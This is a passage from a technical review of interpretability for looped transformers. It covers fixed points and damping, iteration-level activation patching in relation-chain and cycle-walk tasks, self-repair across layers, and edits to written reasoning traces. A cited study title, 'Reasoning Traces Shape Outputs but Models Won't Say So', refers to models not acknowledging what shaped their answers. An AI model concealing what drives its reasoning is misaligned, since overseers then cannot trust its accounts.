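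On some inputs, the state kept oscillating around a fixed point. The remedy was damping, in which the state moves only part of the way at each iteration:

h(t+1) = η·F(h(t), x) + (1 − η)·h(t),

where η is between 0 and 1. For example, the rule h(t+1) = 2.2 − 1.2h(t) has a fixed point at 1, but starting from 0 it gives 2.2, −0.44 and 2.73, with ever larger swings. With η = 0.5, the same start gives 1.1, 0.99 and 1.001.

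Damping doesn't move the fixed points, so the equilibrium summary looks the same, but it does change the effects of some interventions. A one-step patch fades at a different rate. If the process is linear and still settles, a constant push added after the damping has 1/η times its usual effect on the settled state, so the effect doubles when η = 0.5. A researcher therefore needs to know the update rule the network runs, including any damping.

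Stopping also doesn't prove that the state has settled. In some of the experiments, FPRM counted as finished when the largest remaining change was below 10% of the largest value in the state. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) reports a puzzle on which FPRM stopped at a state that wasn't a fixed point.

### Signs that a loop hasn't settled

*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) studied a model the size of GPT-2 with three separate loops in sequence. Steps within each loop became much smaller within 5 to 10 iterations, but the state could keep spiralling while its step size levelled off above zero. A rule that ended the loop when steps were small sometimes did so too early and made predictions worse.

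The state also moved much farther between one loop and the next than in a typical step within a loop. One equilibrium node therefore can't represent all three loops, even though each loop may have settled.

A simpler test is to run the network for longer, because extra iterations change nothing at an exact fixed point. Ouro-1.4B fails this test. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran it for six iterations instead of the four used in training, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a maths prompt fell from a peak of 60.5% to 58.0%.

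Other looped models also change their answers. *SanSi* (2026) describes a decision model trained with eight iterations. Running it for 16 changed 10.8% of its answers, turning 5.1% from right to wrong and 3.3% from wrong to right. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a looped puzzle solver, on sudokus with only one row or one cell missing. The model remained stable on only about 75% of them, and often reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one.

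Some looped networks need extra iterations to reach a good answer, then get worse if they keep running. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained small looped transformers to combine a sequence of operations step by step. On sequences of 32 operations, one group of models improved from 38% accuracy at four iterations to 97% at 16, then fell to 78% at 48. The state at iteration 16 therefore usually gives the right answer, but it is not an equilibrium.

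Zhang and colleagues also point out that measurements made at a fixed point don't show how the network got there. Once a network has settled, skipping an iteration has no effect, whether it solved the problem step by step or all at once. Explaining how the network found its answer therefore requires the unrolled computation, even if the equilibrium summary is correct.

### Which conditions for agreement hold

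The evidence supports an equilibrium summary for some models in ordinary runs, but only after enough iterations:

| Model | Does it settle without intervention? | When a summary is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | Yes, with rare exceptions | Later than iterations 8–11 for many tokens, since their top predictions can still change until then |
| Retrofitted Llama and Parcae | Yes | After the first few iterations, although the exact point varies by token |
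| Logan's model | Yes | From iteration 8 for about 90% of tokens, and from 16 for nearly all |
| Ouro-1.4B | No | At no iteration tested |
| Ouro-2.6B | Unclear | Not established |

Huginn, Retrofitted Llama, Parcae and Logan's model also meet the condition that every iteration uses the same weights and the same input. A design that marks each iteration with its own learned vector, like the one Sesodia and colleagues studied, doesn't strictly meet it.

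Stability in ordinary runs doesn't guarantee that the rest of the network still settles when someone clamps part of it at a value from another run, and none of these studies shows that it does. For Huginn running 16 iterations, a clamp that starts at iteration 1 has the best chance of matching the summary, because it has the most time to take effect.

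## What happens when a looped transformer is patched at one iteration?

A patch at a single iteration changes a computation still in progress, so its effect can depend on how far the computation has got. Two studies show this clearly because they use small networks and puzzles with a known right answer at every step. Liang and colleagues found that a state can carry the right information and still be useless at the wrong iteration. Sesodia and colleagues found that a network patched partway through one problem with a state from another usually gives the answer to the second problem.

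### Two ways to follow a chain of relations

In Liang and colleagues' main task, the prompt names a starting entity and a series of relations. An everyday version would be "Anna, mother, employer, city", which asks for the city of Anna's mother's employer. The prompt doesn't contain the facts, so the network has to learn them in training. In the artificial version, a relation never leads from two different entities to the same one. Two chains that start from different entities but follow the same relations therefore differ at every step, which makes it easy to tell which one a patched network is following.

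They studied two networks. Both repeat a block of three layers, and both learned from the final answer alone, on chains of up to 11 relations. To find the intermediate entities, the researchers applied each network's own output layer to its internal states, a technique called the logit lens. An entity is decodable at a position if this gives the right name. The two networks turned out to work differently:

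- The *fixed-position model* (MR-Loop in the paper) keeps the current entity at the end of the prompt, where the answer will appear. Each iteration applies the next relation and overwrites the entity with the result. This model receives the prompt again at every iteration.
- The *moving-frontier model* (DR-Loop) receives the prompt only once. The first intermediate entity appears at the position of the first relation, the second at the position of the second relation, and so on. The frontier is the furthest position with a decodable entity, and it advances by about one or two positions per iteration.

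### Swapping the current entity

In the fixed-position model, the researchers replaced the state at the answer position with a donor's state from the same iteration. They scored the result at the end of that iteration, so the patch tested a single step. If the recipient's next relation is "employer" and the donor's current entity is Bob, the patched model should move to Bob's employer. On chains of 19 relations, the model made the predicted move in 100% of scored cases at the fifth relation, 93.8% at the 11th and 95.2% at the 14th.

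The test of the moving-frontier model used 64 chains of 14 relations. Each donor had the same relations as its recipient but a different starting entity. Without a patch, the model answered 85.9% correctly. When the donor's state replaced the recipient's at position 5, the model gave the donor's answer in 73.4% of cases and its original answer in 12.5%. Two more models, trained on other sets of relations, gave the donor's answer in 51.6% and 50.0% of cases.

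The 73.4% result comes from a patch that lasted from the third iteration to the 15th and last, not from a one-step patch. Each iteration used the donor's value from that same iteration. Because that value kept changing, the patch wasn't quite a clamp either. In a settled network this wouldn't matter, since the donor's value would be the same at every iteration. An operation like do(a = v) sets a to a single value v, so a summary can't express this experiment.

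Another test replaced the state at position 12 with a donor state that held the same entity but had reached it through different relations. Without a patch, the correct 13th entity had an average probability of 0.745 at its position after the last iteration. The same-entity patch cut this to 0.344, and a donor that held a different entity cut it to 0.038. A summary that records only which entity each position holds would not change under the same-entity patch, even though that patch more than halved the probability of the correct next entity.

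### Live and consumed relations

The fixed-position model must track which relation comes next. Replacing a relation's state with the same relation's state from a later iteration makes the model skip that relation. Liang and colleagues call a relation's state *live* at the iteration that normally uses it and *consumed* two iterations later.

They also looked for what separates the two. For each of the 5th to 11th relations, they subtracted the consumed state from the live one, then averaged the differences over 64 chains. This gave a single direction for each place in the block where they patched. They then inserted consumed states with and without this direction, for one iteration only, and checked whether the model reached the right next entity:

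| Relation patched | No patch | Consumed state | Consumed state plus the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 100% | 9.4% | 100% |
| 14th | 93.8% | 9.4% | 93.8% |
| 17th | 81.2% | 9.4% | 85.9% |

The 14th and 17th relations were not used to find the direction, and they are beyond the chain lengths used in training. Adding a random direction of the same length to the consumed state left accuracy at 9.4% for the 6th and 14th relations. Subtracting the found direction from a live state did the same damage as inserting a consumed state.

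Conversely, restoring the live state of an already used relation made the model apply it a second time in all 58 scored cases. Consumed states from one, two, three or four iterations later all made the model skip exactly one relation, so the state seems to mark a relation as used without recording how long ago.

In a further experiment, the researchers clamped every relation's state at the value it had just reached, from one iteration onwards. The model stopped advancing and kept attending to the 13th relation for the rest of the run. In a network at equilibrium, holding states at their current values would change nothing.

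The difference between live and consumed states also appeared in a model trained on repeated arithmetic. Using a consumed state lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 17.2%, and adding the direction raised it to 90.6%. In a model trained on a third task, the patch moved attention to the next item, but the current result stayed correct.

### Fresh and aged entities

The moving-frontier model has a similar distinction for entities. A *fresh* state is taken from a position just after its entity becomes decodable, and an *aged* state is taken from the same position five iterations later.

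The researchers copied the state that held a chain's second entity to the frontier, for example to position 5, held it there for one iteration, and then let the model run on. If the model can use the copied entity, it should apply the sixth relation to it and produce the result at position 6. Their score is the highest average probability this result reached at any later iteration. It measures how clearly the result appeared, not how often the model's final answer was right.

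The logit lens still gave the correct entity for the aged state in 96.9% of cases, but the aged state's next-step score was only 0.038, compared with 0.650 for the fresh state.

To find what had changed, they took the difference δ between the fresh and aged states in each of 64 chains and computed

v = (average length of δ) × (average of δ) / (length of the average of δ).

The vector v points along the average difference and is as long as a typical individual difference. Adding v to the aged state raised its score to 0.698, slightly above the fresh state's. Subtracting v from the fresh state lowered its score to 0.031.

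The same vector also worked at later positions:

| Position patched | Aged state | Fresh state | Aged state plus v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.650 | 0.698 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.614 | 0.636 |
| 11 | 0.005 | 0.551 | 0.666 |
| 12 | 0.016 | 0.336 | 0.555 |
| 14 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.217 |
| 16 | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.115 |

By position 16, well beyond the training range, even a fresh state had little effect.

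The position that receives the entity also has to be at the right stage, or the entity and relation can fail to combine even when both are correct. Resetting position 6 to its state from before any iterations, while keeping the fresh entity at position 5, lowered the score from 0.650 to 0.057. Position 6 still held the right relation, with a probability close to 1.

Two other models showed the same pattern. In one, the aged state was decodable in every case, but it scored only 0.050, compared with 0.612 for the fresh state. Adding a direction computed for that model raised the score to 0.935. These experiments don't isolate a single switch inside the network, because fresh and aged states also differ in size and other ways.

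The duration of the intervention matters here too. The fresh entity needed only one iteration at the frontier to affect the next position. In an ordinary run the entity always ages, but a clamp at the fresh value would also prevent that, so its effects could differ from those of both the one-iteration patch and the donor-following replacement at position 5.

### Does the effect fade?

In a linear process that settles, the effect of a one-step patch eventually fades to zero. Liang and colleagues tried such a patch in the moving-frontier model, on chains of 29 relations. At the start of the ninth iteration, they replaced only position 13's state with the state it would reach at the end of that iteration, which put it one update ahead of the other positions.

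The peak probability of the correct entity fell from 0.777 to 0.040 at position 14 and from 0.723 to 0.067 at position 15. Neither entity recovered over the next 21 iterations. If each iteration multiplied a disturbance by 0.8, less than 1% of it would remain by then. But entities also become less decodable late in an ordinary run, so the peak values don't show how far apart the patched and unpatched runs were at the end.

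The final answer gives a clearer test. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* describes patches to a model that follows chains of ten relations in six iterations. At the start of one iteration, the researchers changed the state at the last position with a confidently decodable entity. They replaced only the part of the state that predicts the entity's identity, then let the model finish:

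| Iteration patched | Entities decodable so far | Donor's answer after the patch | Donor's answer after a random patch of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98.6% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 97.2% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 94.3% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 79.1% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 8 | 88.4% | 20.8% |

After patches at iterations 1 to 4, the model almost never predicted the donor's answer until the fifth iteration, when it did so 77% to 98% of the time. A researcher who checked the output one iteration after an early patch would have seen almost no effect on the answer, even though the patch had already changed the rest of the chain.

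Disturbances do fade in some larger models. Noise in the starting state has little effect on language models that receive the prompt again at every iteration. But when Olszowiec and colleagues tested models that carry the prompt only in their state, a single addition of noise four times the size of the state, at the last token of the prompt, made every model produce broken text or fluent text about something else. In one of them, LoopUS, the gap between the noisy and normal runs grew nine- to tenfold over the loop.

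But the fixed-position model receives the prompt again at every iteration and still rarely recovers from its own mistakes. On chains of 19 relations, 21 of 64 runs went wrong with at least one intermediate step left in which to recover. Two of these later reached a correct entity, but neither stayed correct. On chains of 29 relations, all 64 runs went wrong and none recovered permanently. This is probably because the prompt contains the starting entity and the relations but not the current entity, so a model that loses the current entity would have to start the chain again.

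*LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) reports a related result from rotating the state once during a run in several other looped designs. Immediately after the rotation, the state still decoded exactly correctly in at least 96.9% of cases for every model, but a later step went wrong in 56–100% of them. Some runs then recovered. In one design the recovery rate ranged from 38% to 97% depending on the training run, and a rotation of one radian cut it to 7.5–14.5%. Some of these models can therefore correct a small disturbance but not a large one. Replacing a state with a donor's is often a large disturbance.

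### Walking around a cycle

Sesodia and colleagues used a puzzle called permutation traversal. The prompt lists, in shuffled order, the links of a cycle of 16 numbered nodes, then gives a starting node and a number of steps. In their example, a four-step walk from node 3 passes through 11, 6 and 2 and ends at 9. Unlike in the relation task, the prompt contains every fact the network needs, and the network applies the same rule at every step.

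The main model has a four-layer block that runs for eight iterations. The researchers trained it to predict every next token in the prompts, including the answers, but gave it no training signal for the intermediate nodes of a walk. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each node of the walk from the state at the position just before the answer. They counted a node as decodable when a probe was at least 50 percentage points more accurate than one trained on shuffled labels.

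The nodes became decodable one after another, in a pattern the paper calls a staircase. How many steps the model took per iteration depended on how many iterations it had in training. For walks of eight steps:

| Layers in the block | Iterations | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one step per iteration in two of three training runs, finishing by iteration 12 |
| 4 | 8 | Roughly one step per iteration overall, with a slower start and some double steps |
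| 8 | 4 | Several steps per iteration |

Iteration 3 is a different stage of the computation in each model. To predict a patch's effect, a researcher needs to know how far the computation has progressed when the patch is applied, which the iteration number alone doesn't show.

Earlier nodes also fade from the state. In the main model, a probe's reading of a node stayed at or above half its peak strength for only about two more iterations. By the end of an eight-step walk, most of the nodes that led to the answer have faded.

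### Patching the walk partway

In the patching test, the donor and recipient prompts described the same cycle but had different starting nodes. After a chosen iteration, the researchers copied the donor's states into the recipient at two positions, the one just before the answer and the one holding the answer's first digit. They needed both positions because some nodes have two-digit numbers, and when they patched only the first position, the second digit matched the donor's in less than a tenth of cases.

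In one example, the recipient starts at node 3 and would normally answer 9, while the donor starts at node 0. If the patch comes after the second iteration, the model completes the donor's walk and answers 7.

On walks of six steps, two of the five training runs gave the donor's answer every time if the patch came after iteration 2 or later. A third run gave it 97% of the time when the patch came after iteration 2, and at least 99.8% of the time when it came after a later iteration. A fourth run reached 100% only when the patch came after iteration 6 or later. The fifth run, which answered only 76% of these questions correctly without a patch, gave the donor's answer 46–70% of the time.

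An untrained model gave neither the donor's answer nor the recipient's, so copying the state does not produce the donor's answer without learned computation. This is a weak control, because an untrained model almost never produces a valid node.

These results show that the answer depends on the patched states, but they don't prove that the model takes the current node from the state and looks up the next link in the prompt. A state that held only the donor's starting node, or the donor's whole route, could lead to the same answer.

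A stricter test used a donor with a different cycle. Suppose the patch comes after two steps of a six-step walk. If the state holds only the current node, the model should start from the node the donor had reached and follow the recipient's links for the remaining four steps. The model gave the resulting node more often than chance in only one of five training runs, and in at most 19% of answers in that run. So the patched state probably carries more than the current node, such as information about the donor's cycle. In Liang and colleagues' fixed-position experiment, the model passed the equivalent test by applying the recipient's relation to the donor's entity in over 90% of cases.

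### What a settled summary leaves out

The cycle puzzle shows why removing the iteration index fails. Let z(t) be the node after t steps and π the rule that gives the next node. The walk is

z(t+1) = π(z(t)).

Without the index, the equation becomes z = π(z), which holds only for a node that links to itself. A cycle of 16 nodes has no such node, so the equation has no solution.

A modeller could instead write a summary that goes straight from the question to the answer, such as "the answer is the node four steps from the start". This is correct for every ordinary run of a model that solves the task, but it has no variable for the node the model has reached partway through, which the patch is meant to change.

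A third option is a summary with one node for the state at the answer position, labelled "the answer" because that is what the state represents once it settles. In the illustration, under this summary, setting the node to the donor's state after two iterations should make the model output the donor's second node. The patched model instead finished the walk and output the fourth node, 7. The summary fails because the same position holds an intermediate result at one iteration and the answer at another.

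Adding a variable for whether each relation is live or consumed would help only if researchers observed the network during the run. By the end, the model has normally consumed every relation, so the variable has the same value for all of them, and data from finished runs can't show what changing it would do.

A better summary would record both the content of a state and how far the computation has progressed. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* gives some evidence that these two can be enough. The researchers chose donors that had reached the same entity by a different route and were equally far along their chains. Even when the researchers replaced the whole state at that position, the model kept its original answer in 98.3–99.5% of cases. The same-entity donor in Liang and colleagues' model did much more damage, but that patch lasted for many iterations and affected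 a step beyond the training range. Either difference might explain the result.

The steps in such a summary must also be steps the network takes. Liang and colleagues found models that gave correct answers on some arithmetic tasks although many of the intermediate results were hard to decode. Some tasks don't require those results. If the next step is to multiply by 10, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50, then 3 and 8 both give 31, so a network doesn't need to store which of the two it had. In one of Sesodia and colleagues' training runs, the model answered 99% of eight-step questions correctly, although steps 2 to 7 never became decodable.

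All of these models are small and were trained on synthetic tasks. The main cycle model has about 3.2 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as Huginn. Sesodia and colleagues note that an earlier study found little sign of a step-by-step chain in Huginn. They suggest that the study's methods may have missed it, or that Huginn may not form one because it was trained on ordinary text with a varying number of iterations. They don't claim that staircases form in language models trained this way.

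## Can the layers of an ordinary transformer be treated as one repeated update?

An ordinary transformer uses each layer once, so it has no loop that could settle. Researchers often describe its depth as repetition, in which each layer reads the residual stream and adds a small correction to a running estimate. The results about patches and clamps in loops might apply to depth if every layer made the same kind of correction, but in practice the layers differ too much. Later layers do often compensate for damage to earlier ones.

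### A running guess

The idea comes from residual networks for image recognition, which also add each block's output to a running state. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave it a precise form. Let the loss L measure how wrong the network's answer is. If block j makes a small update F_j to the state h_j, it changes the loss by about

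F_j(h_j) · ∂L/∂h_j.

A negative value means the block improved the guess. In four networks trained on small images, the updates at every block pointed, on average, in a direction that reduces the loss, most strongly at the higher blocks.

In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its own size, and removing one could ruin the network's accuracy. Removing a later block usually made little difference. But the later blocks weren't copies of one another, and simply making blocks share weights caused the states to grow out of control.

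The logit lens decodes a language model's intermediate states into its running guess at the next token, but it doesn't always work. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens, which first applies a small learned translation for each layer, gave interpretable predictions in those earlier layers. This suggests that the format of the guess changes with depth, whereas a state near a fixed point would keep the same format.

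One study reviewed in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) also divides depth into four stages: joining word pieces, building features, combining features into candidate next tokens, and suppressing irrelevant features. Only the last two stages look much like correcting a guess.

Neighbouring layers often have very similar states, but this is weak evidence that the states are settling, because each state contains all the earlier updates. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) show this in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, using a score that runs from 1, when all layers have equivalent states, up to the number of layers, when the states are unrelated. Even if every layer's update were unrelated to the others, the score would be only 2L/(L + 1) for L layers, or about 1.94 for 32 layers.

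Fifteen of the 16 language models tested scored 20–44% below this reference, largely because their updates were correlated. A low score doesn't show convergence either, since a network that added the same vector at every layer would get the minimum score of 1 while its state kept growing.

### Why the equilibrium results don't carry over

A state h is a fixed point of layer ℓ if the layer's update G_ℓ(h) is zero. The whole stack has a shared fixed point only if the same h makes every layer's update zero, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that such a state exists.

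Small patches still follow a simple rule. Suppose a patch changes the residual stream by δ just before layer s, and let J_k be the matrix of slopes of layer k's update in the unpatched run. The change at the output of the last layer, L, is then approximately

(I + J_L) ⋯ (I + J_(s+1)) · (I + J_s) · δ.

The I in each factor carries the patch forward unchanged through the residual stream, and J_k is layer k's response to the patch. If no later layer responds, the whole patch reaches the end. In a loop close to a stable fixed point, all the factors are the same matrix and the product shrinks to zero, but a product of different matrices may not.

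For example, suppose odd layers turn a disturbance (a, b) into (0.5a + 2b, 0.5b), and even layers turn it into (0.5a, 2a + 0.5b). Repeating either rule alone eventually shrinks any disturbance to zero. But when the rules alternate, a disturbance of (0, 1) grows to (1, 4.25) after two layers and about (4.5, 19.1) after four.

*Transformer Field Theory* treats a patch as a source inserted at one depth and tests this description in GPT-2-style models. A single backward pass gives the slope of the output score with respect to the state where the patch is inserted. For small patches, multiplying this slope by the patch predicts its effect well without running the patched model.

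The paper also took the difference between the states for prompts such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is", and added it to the first prompt's run at the final token. The effect was weak in early layers and rose sharply near the end. Part of this rise is guaranteed, because a full-strength patch replaces the entire state at that token, and after the last layer the next-token prediction depends only on that state. A large effect late in the network therefore shows that the information has reached the final token by then, but does not show that the late layers computed it. Testing what a layer contributes requires patching that layer's own update instead of the whole state.

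### Copied layers and looped layers

Some ordinary transformers come closer to repetition because of how researchers train them. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, studied networks that start shallow and grow during training by copying layers in the middle. The copies start out identical but then learn separately. The researchers compared one grown network with an ordinary one and two looped ones, all 24 layers deep when unrolled:

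| Network | Structure | Accuracy on simple reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 separate layers | 34.6% |
| Grown | 24 separate layers, many of which began as copies | 48.0% |
| Fully looped | 4 layers, repeated 6 times | 33.8% |
| Looped in the middle | 4 separate layers, 4 layers repeated 4 times, 4 separate layers | 39.9% |

In both the grown and looped networks, the late layers changed the prediction more than they did in the ordinary network. The relative size of the attention updates also rose and fell every four layers, which is the size of the copied or looped block.

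The four networks responded differently to reordering, however. Swapping even a single layer in the middle hurt the fully looped network far more than the middle-looped, grown and ordinary networks, which were about equally robust. Similar patterns of activity therefore don't guarantee similar responses to an intervention.

The grown network also wasn't at an equilibrium, because extra passes changed its results. Repeating a middle block of four layers, with no further training, as much as doubled the accuracy of grown networks on a copying task. One extra pass gave most of the gain, and more than two often made the results worse.

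A layer in a grown network is one of several related layers with separate weights. Patching one of them tests only that layer, and a small effect may mean that the related layers can perform a similar computation.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of the correct next token (a logit is the score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities). If a researcher removes the component and a later layer's contribution rises by 1.4 in response, the logit falls by only 0.6.

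The *direct effect* of the removal is the change when every other component keeps its original output, here a fall of 2. The *total effect* is the change when the later layers can respond, here a fall of 0.6. The later layers' response, which offsets the other 1.4, is called self-repair. In the formula for small patches, it corresponds to a J of −0.7, which leaves 30% of the disturbance.

Two quite different mechanisms can give these numbers:

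| Mechanism | Run | Component | Later layer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Normal | 2 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| | Component removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | Normal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| | Component removed | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With erasure, the later layer normally cancels most of what the component writes, so removing the component also removes the cancellation. With backup, the later layer takes over only when the component is missing. The total effect alone is not enough to distinguish erasure from backup.

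The bathtub separates the two effects in a similar way, since a larger drain has a lasting effect on the outflow only if someone holds the depth fixed. The comparison fails after that because the tub keeps adjusting until its outflow returns to normal, while an ordinary transformer has no such feedback loop within a single forward pass. Its later layers each respond once, and no equation requires the output to return to its old value, so they can compensate too little or too much.

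### The original experiments

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original top prediction.

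In the main examples, removing an attention layer's output made a later attention layer contribute more. Some of the late MLPs (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) normally lowered the top prediction's logit, and they lowered it less after the removal. Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle depths, where repair was strongest. At layer 23, the direct effect of the removal explained 92% of the variation in the response. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't have caused the repair.

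Removing an early layer, by contrast, had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because later layers depended on its output. Ranking components by direct effect therefore undervalues early layers. When later layers compensate for a component's removal, ranking by total effect undervalues that component.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test on ordinary training text with single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Repair occurred in several model families, but it was partial on average and varied widely between tokens. Removing a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

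They attribute possibly 30% of the repair to normalization, which divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so normalization amplifies everything that remains. For example, suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If the amplification is 2%, removing the head gives a logit of 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5, without any later head or MLP changing its output.

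Rushing and Nanda speculate that iterative refinement could explain why self-repair exists, since layers that correct a running guess would also tend to correct a damaged one.

### Does the network react, or was the response already there?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the opposition exists before anything is removed. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the signal for the verdict. They then varied the strength λ of that signal rather than only deleting it, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint.

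They then measured how much a later unit r, such as a neuron, supported the correct verdict at each strength. Between −1 and 1, this support was close to a straight line,

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ.

A unit that switches on only after damage would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these sloped downwards, meaning they opposed the signal more when it was stronger. One neuron in Gemma went from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. This resembles the erasure row of the table more than the backup row.

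On the same scale, deleting a neuron isn't neutral. Suppose its value is 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to 0 in the true statement's run corresponds to λ = −4. This is far past the false statement's value, λ = −1, and could make the neuron look more important than removing only its true-or-false signal would.

Ahmad and colleagues claim a single explanation for self-repair, but they tested it mainly on one task at one answer position. In a second task, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same rule. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. One likely reason is that reversing a signal needn't shrink the residual stream as much as deleting a component does.

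*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) gives related evidence from a hybrid vision model. It compared removing a block with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation by later layers depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance.

### The same damage in models of different sizes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, break self-repair into parts that add up. Their task asks a model to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and the score is the right name's logit minus the wrong one's. They removed attention heads that retrieve the right name and wrote the fall in the score as

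H = D − R − B − N.

D is the removed contribution, R is the change in heads that normally suppress the predicted name, B is the change in all other components, and N is the effect of normalization. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced a repair of 0.97, with 0.32 from R, 0.51 from B and 0.14 from N.

They also tested what happens when some of the later heads can't respond. In the Pythia family of models, they removed a similar contribution at each size and held selected heads at their normal outputs:

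| Model size (parameters) | Contribution removed | Fall in score, all free to respond | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, removing the heads slightly improved the score, so an ordinary ablation would suggest that they don't matter. Nearly the whole loss appears when the responding heads are held fixed. The largest model repaired much less of the damage overall, although its backup heads still helped. The same direct contribution can therefore look unimportant in one model and important in another. In the two larger models, the score falls by more than the removed contribution when both sets are held fixed, because other components can still change and make the damage worse.

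*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that whether later layers repair the effect of an intervention can also depend on the intervention's depth. In models that make predictions from tables of data, performance sometimes dropped right after a skipped, repeated or swapped layer and then recovered in later layers. One of these models, TabPFN 2.5, typically didn't recover from interventions in early layers.

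### More than one route to a fact

A patch can also have little effect because the network can compute the same result in other layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first took the state at the name's tokens from one layer and held it fixed through every later layer, which is a clamp across depth. On average, the model still answered correctly when the clamp began after about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen.

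Next, they looked for a small set of layers that was enough to process the name. They passed the name's state through only the chosen layers, and gave the skipped layers states from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process the name.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the main route, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
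| Main routes that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different route that also works | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the alternative route | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Joining the start of one route to the end of another produced at least one further working route for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. The search didn't try every combination of layers, so the true redundancy could be higher.

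A layer can therefore be essential to one route even if the model can reach the same answer without it. If patching the layer has no effect, the model may normally use it but have reached the answer another way after the patch. If patching changes the answer, the layer may be one of several necessary steps, and the fact needn't be stored there.

The state at the end of a route often wasn't enough, either. When the later layers received only that state and everything before it was replaced, the main route failed in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. Later tokens had often already drawn necessary information from the earlier states. An equilibrium summary that kept only the final state of the name would lose that information.

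Hochman and colleagues' patches show what the layers can do when the usual route is blocked, but the researchers caution that the model may never use the alternative routes in an ordinary run.

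## What changes when the loop runs through written reasoning?

A reasoning model's loop passes through the text it writes, so anyone can intervene by editing that text, without access to the network's internals. The model may check, repeat or bypass an edited step, and a causal graph with the written steps as its nodes doesn't show which of these happens.

### A transcript that only grows

Let c(t) be the transcript after t steps, meaning the question and all the reasoning so far. At each step the model samples a continuation w(t), and the program appends it:

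c(t+1) = c(t) + w(t),

where + means "followed by". This looks like a residual update, but it isn't a repeated map on a state of fixed size. A looped transformer can overwrite its state. Here, a mistake on line 3 is still there when the model writes line 40, even if line 20 corrects it. Two transcripts that differ in one word will always differ in that word, so no step can bring them back together. Only what the model writes next can become the same again.

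The probability of each final answer can still settle. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as converged once more than 98% of resampled continuations give the same answer. High confidence at one moment is not enough to show that the answer has settled. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a test that cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and prompts the model for an answer, and it separates confident guesses that match the final answer from those that later change.

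If 60% of continuations from this point end in a certain answer, the probability of that answer, averaged over everything the model might write next, is still 60%. In individual runs, the probability moves towards 0% or 100% depending on what the model writes, so the runs don't all converge to a single state, whereas under a contraction they would.

Because the model samples its output, the effect of an edit is a difference between two distributions, and comparing one answer before the edit with one after it shows very little. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted hints into the reasoning of three models. The experiment used 50 questions and collected 100 answers per question, model and condition, or 45,000 in all. Even 100 answers give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate is typically off by about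 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates by about 7.

### What "changing a step" can mean

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. Someone changes 68 to 78 and lets the model continue. A graph with arrows from the two partial results to the answer predicts 340 + 78 = 418.

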